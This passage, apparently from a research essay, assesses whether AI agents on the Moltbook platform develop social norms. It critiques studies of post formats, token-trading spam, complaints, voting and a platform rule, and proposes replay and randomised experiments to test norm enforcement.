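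The prompt defined a norm as "a structured format" that members use consistently, beyond the general habits of internet or AI writing. One of its examples was a marketplace where every post lists an item, its price and its condition. A yes answer means ten posts share a distinctive layout. The model's input included no reactions to posts that broke the layout, and nothing about what the posters expected of one another. The ten posts were also the most typical of their cluster, so they were probably more alike than the rest.

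One program could have written all ten. This is a real possibility on Moltbook, where four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data.

Feng and colleagues checked the labels against posts in mbc-20, a scheme in which agents created and traded tokens by posting a short piece of code. Such posts made up 57.2% of the dataset, and a simple text search can find them. Nearly all posts in clusters the model had labelled as token trading contained the code, and almost none in other clusters did. The model can evidently recognise a rigid machine format, but this doesn't show that it labels looser ones correctly. Token posts are also a poor example of a norm. If software ignores a token post in the wrong format, agents have a reason to get the format right whatever other agents think.

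The study lacks a baseline from agents working alone. Researchers could give fresh copies of the same models a community's name and description, but none of its posts, and see how they write. If the copies produced the same layout, the community's posts wouldn't be needed to explain it. There is some reason to suspect they would, because the communities were less distinct than their names suggest. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of the communities with at least ten posts covered nearly all the topics.

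### Complaints about token posts

Feng and colleagues also looked for agents defending their communities against token posts. They excluded 29 communities whose descriptions mentioned cryptocurrency or token trading. Token posts appeared in 47 of the remaining 160. They found 886 posts that discussed the token trade in ordinary language, and 305 of these were complaints, 217 open and 88 mild. The others mentioned the trade without judgement.

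Feng and colleagues describe this as enforcement "across community boundaries", because complaints appeared in half of the 60 communities that discussed token posts but had received none. But a complaint is unlikely to restrain a token trader who never reads the community where it appears, and there were nearly 2,000 token posts for every complaint.

The complaints show that some agents will call token posts a nuisance. A model could have learned to do this from decades of people complaining about spam on forums, without any experience of Moltbook. To have a normative expectation, agents would also have to believe that other agents disapprove of token posts.

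Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, had earlier reported signs of norm enforcement in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. Posts that contained instructions drew a larger share of warnings than other posts. However, the study used keywords to identify both, counting posts with words like "use" or "should" as instructions and comments with words like "unsafe" or "risky" as norm enforcement. A post about running a command will attract talk of safety whether or not there is a norm against posting it. The study also had no data on whether anyone carried out the instructions or stopped giving them after a warning.

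### Whether criticism changed what agents did

In Feng and colleagues' data, 65.6% of posts drew no comment, but most of these may have been posts of code made to obtain a token. If none of the token posts drew a comment, about 80% of the other posts did. That would fit the 81% that *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports, using data that end on 8 February and leave out posts repeated more than 1,000 times. The uncommented posts are therefore weak evidence that agents ignored one another. Silence can be a way of shunning a person, but it doesn't affect a program that posts only to obtain a token, because the program doesn't need readers.

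Even when agents commented, they rarely had a conversation. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, compared five Moltbook communities with five similar ones on Reddit. They searched for replies that challenged an earlier comment, for example by asking for a source. The challenged author came back in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. In only four of the 1,005 Moltbook cases, the author returned and addressed the objection.

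An agent might still change its behaviour without replying. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the later comments of 234 challenged agents with those of 234 similar, unchallenged agents. They found no significant difference in how cautiously the agents wrote, how often they challenged others, or how long their comments were.

This is the most direct evidence on whether criticism changed conduct, but it is weak. A language model used to check the replies that the search flagged on Moltbook classified only 22% as real challenges. If the same rate applies here, only about 50 of the 234 agents had been challenged. The measures are also too general to show whether an agent stopped doing the specific thing another agent had objected to. On Reddit, challenged authors did change more than others, but the change was just as large when the researchers replaced the date of the challenge with an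 arbitrary earlier one. So the method doesn't show that criticism changes people either.

The Moltbook agents may not have seen the criticism. Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility by giving models a claim they had supposedly made and varying what they learned about a reply to it. GPT-5.4 used words of concession or clarification in 40.9% of cases when it could read the challenge, but in only 7.8% when it couldn't. The rate was about the same (7.3%) when it read a comment of the same length on the same topic that didn't challenge the claim. The researchers could not have learned this from Moltbook's logs, where an agent that never saw a challenge looks the same as one that read it and ignored it. But the experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether an agent that concedes a point will then act differently.

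Agents can also reward or punish one another by voting, but they hardly ever used votes to punish. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments and 19,340 on 1.3 million posts. Upvotes don't seem to have guided agents much. In the socialisation study, Li and colleagues took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the best ones. On average they were no closer than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Agents' posts also didn't become more like the posts they had commented on.

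Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about upvotes. They found that among the agents with the most karma, around 60% of posts came after the agent's most upvoted one, and they interpret this as a response to reward. But close to half would come after it even if votes had no effect, and the share would be higher for agents whose top post came early, when Moltbook was getting the most attention. The comparison with shuffled scores is more convincing, although it covers only the content and wording of posts. An agent could respond to votes by posting less often or no longer repeating itself, without changing either.

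### The platform's rule against crypto promotion

A rule from Moltbook itself did reduce the number of token posts. On 14 February, the platform added a line to its instruction file forbidding cryptocurrency promotion in m/general, by far the largest community. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that crypto posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 a day in the week before to 4,167 a day in the week after.

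This overstates the rule's effect, because crypto posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% of all posts in m/general. If these shares cover the same two weeks, other posts fell by about 79%. If crypto posts had fallen at the same rate, there would still have been about 5,100 a day, so the rule may explain only about 900 fewer posts a day. Crypto posts rose from 15.1% to 53.1% of m/general after 25 February, when the platform began requiring agents to solve puzzles before their posts became visible and loosened its advice on whom to follow.

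Nobody chose at random which agents would get the new rule, and there was no second Moltbook without it, although researchers often call such changes natural experiments. Complaints, the rule and a general loss of interest may all have contributed to the decline. The timing of the flood is also uncertain, which would make it hard to establish whether complaints came before the decline. Feng and colleagues' figures imply about 371,000 posts on 9 February, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues put the peak at about 149,000 a day on 11 and 12 February.

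If the agents had a norm against token posts, it was too weak to prevent the rebound. The platform's limits had a clearer effect. On 8 February it capped the activity of new agents, and their average number of actions on their first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0.

### Applying the four tests

The studies suggest two candidates for a norm on Moltbook, the recurring formats and a rule against token posts.

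| Test | Recurring formats | Rule against token posts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Partly met, since many communities have recurring layouts | Not shown, since more than half of all posts broke the supposed rule | The number of agents behind each pattern, and what the same models do alone |
| Expectations | Untested | Untested, though some agents objected in words | Copies of real agents, with their memories, that receive different information about what other members do and approve of |
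| Maintenance | Untested | No effect of complaints found, but nobody has removed them to see what happens | Hiding complaints and votes from randomly chosen agents |
| Alternative outcomes | Untested, since communities with different layouts also differ in other ways | Untested | Many new communities with the same description and the same mix of models |

If a few programs produce most of the violations, more than half of the posts can break a rule that most agents follow. So researchers would need to know what share of the agents that could have traded tokens did so.

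Expectations would be difficult to measure with a survey on the platform itself. Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got valid recommendations. These posts asked about fame rather than conduct, but a survey about norms would probably get similarly few responses.

So nobody has shown that Moltbook's agents have a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, or even a pattern that they maintain among themselves. The evidence doesn't rule out either, particularly in small communities whose behavior doesn't show up in the overall figures.

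### Replaying the logs

For the token posts, the kind of replay that Anagnou and Salge suggest could work as follows:

1. Restore Moltbook as it was just before the flood, including every agent's model, instructions and memory.
2. Run it forward several times without changing anything. If the copies don't roughly reproduce what happened, the reconstruction isn't good enough to use.
3. Run it again with complaints and downvotes hidden from all agents.
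4. Run it again with complaints visible but without the platform's rule of 14 February.

Suppose the unchanged copies end the month with 4,000 to 6,000 token posts a day. If the copies without complaints end with around 15,000, complaints were holding the number down. But if the unchanged copies had ranged from 2,000 to 20,000, a single altered copy with 15,000 would not show that complaints had any effect.

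To test whether agents copy their formats from each other, an experimenter could show them posts with the same content in a different layout. Hiding all posts would be a worse test, because the agents would have nothing to respond to and might write differently for that reason alone. If they kept to the old layout, it probably came from their models, instructions or memories. If they adopted the new one, they were copying what they saw, but that still wouldn't show that anyone disapproved of other layouts.

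The public logs aren't enough for any of this. They contain posts and comments, but not the agents' private instructions and memories, or a record of what each agent read. They also seldom identify the model behind an agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents named one in their profiles. Researchers could substitute a current model, but it might behave differently, and its training data might include text about Moltbook.

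Researchers can replay the agents but not their owners. Suppose an owner read the complaints on 10 February and told an agent to stop trading tokens. If the replay repeats that instruction on schedule, the agent will stop even in the copy without complaints. If the replay leaves it out, the agent may keep trading in every copy. Either way, the complaints will seem to have had no effect. The researchers would need a model of how owners react, and the result would depend on that model.

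Small differences between the replay and the log also accumulate. Once an agent in the replay writes something new, the logged replies to its original post no longer make sense, so the simulation has to generate new replies too. After a few days, the replay may have little in common with the log. Running many replays of a few hours each would be more reliable, but could miss a norm that takes weeks to fade after enforcement stops.

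Moltbook's operators could avoid most of these problems by experimenting on the live site. They could hide complaints from a random half of the agents that post tokens and count how many tokens each half posts over the next month. The agents' owners could still react, and nobody would need to reconstruct an agent's memory. But the two halves would still read each other's posts, so if complaints persuaded some agents to stop, agents in the other half might copy them, and the experiment would understate the effect. Hiding complaints from everyone in randomly chosen communities would reduce this problem, especially since Feng and colleagues found that 85.6% of agents took part in only one community.
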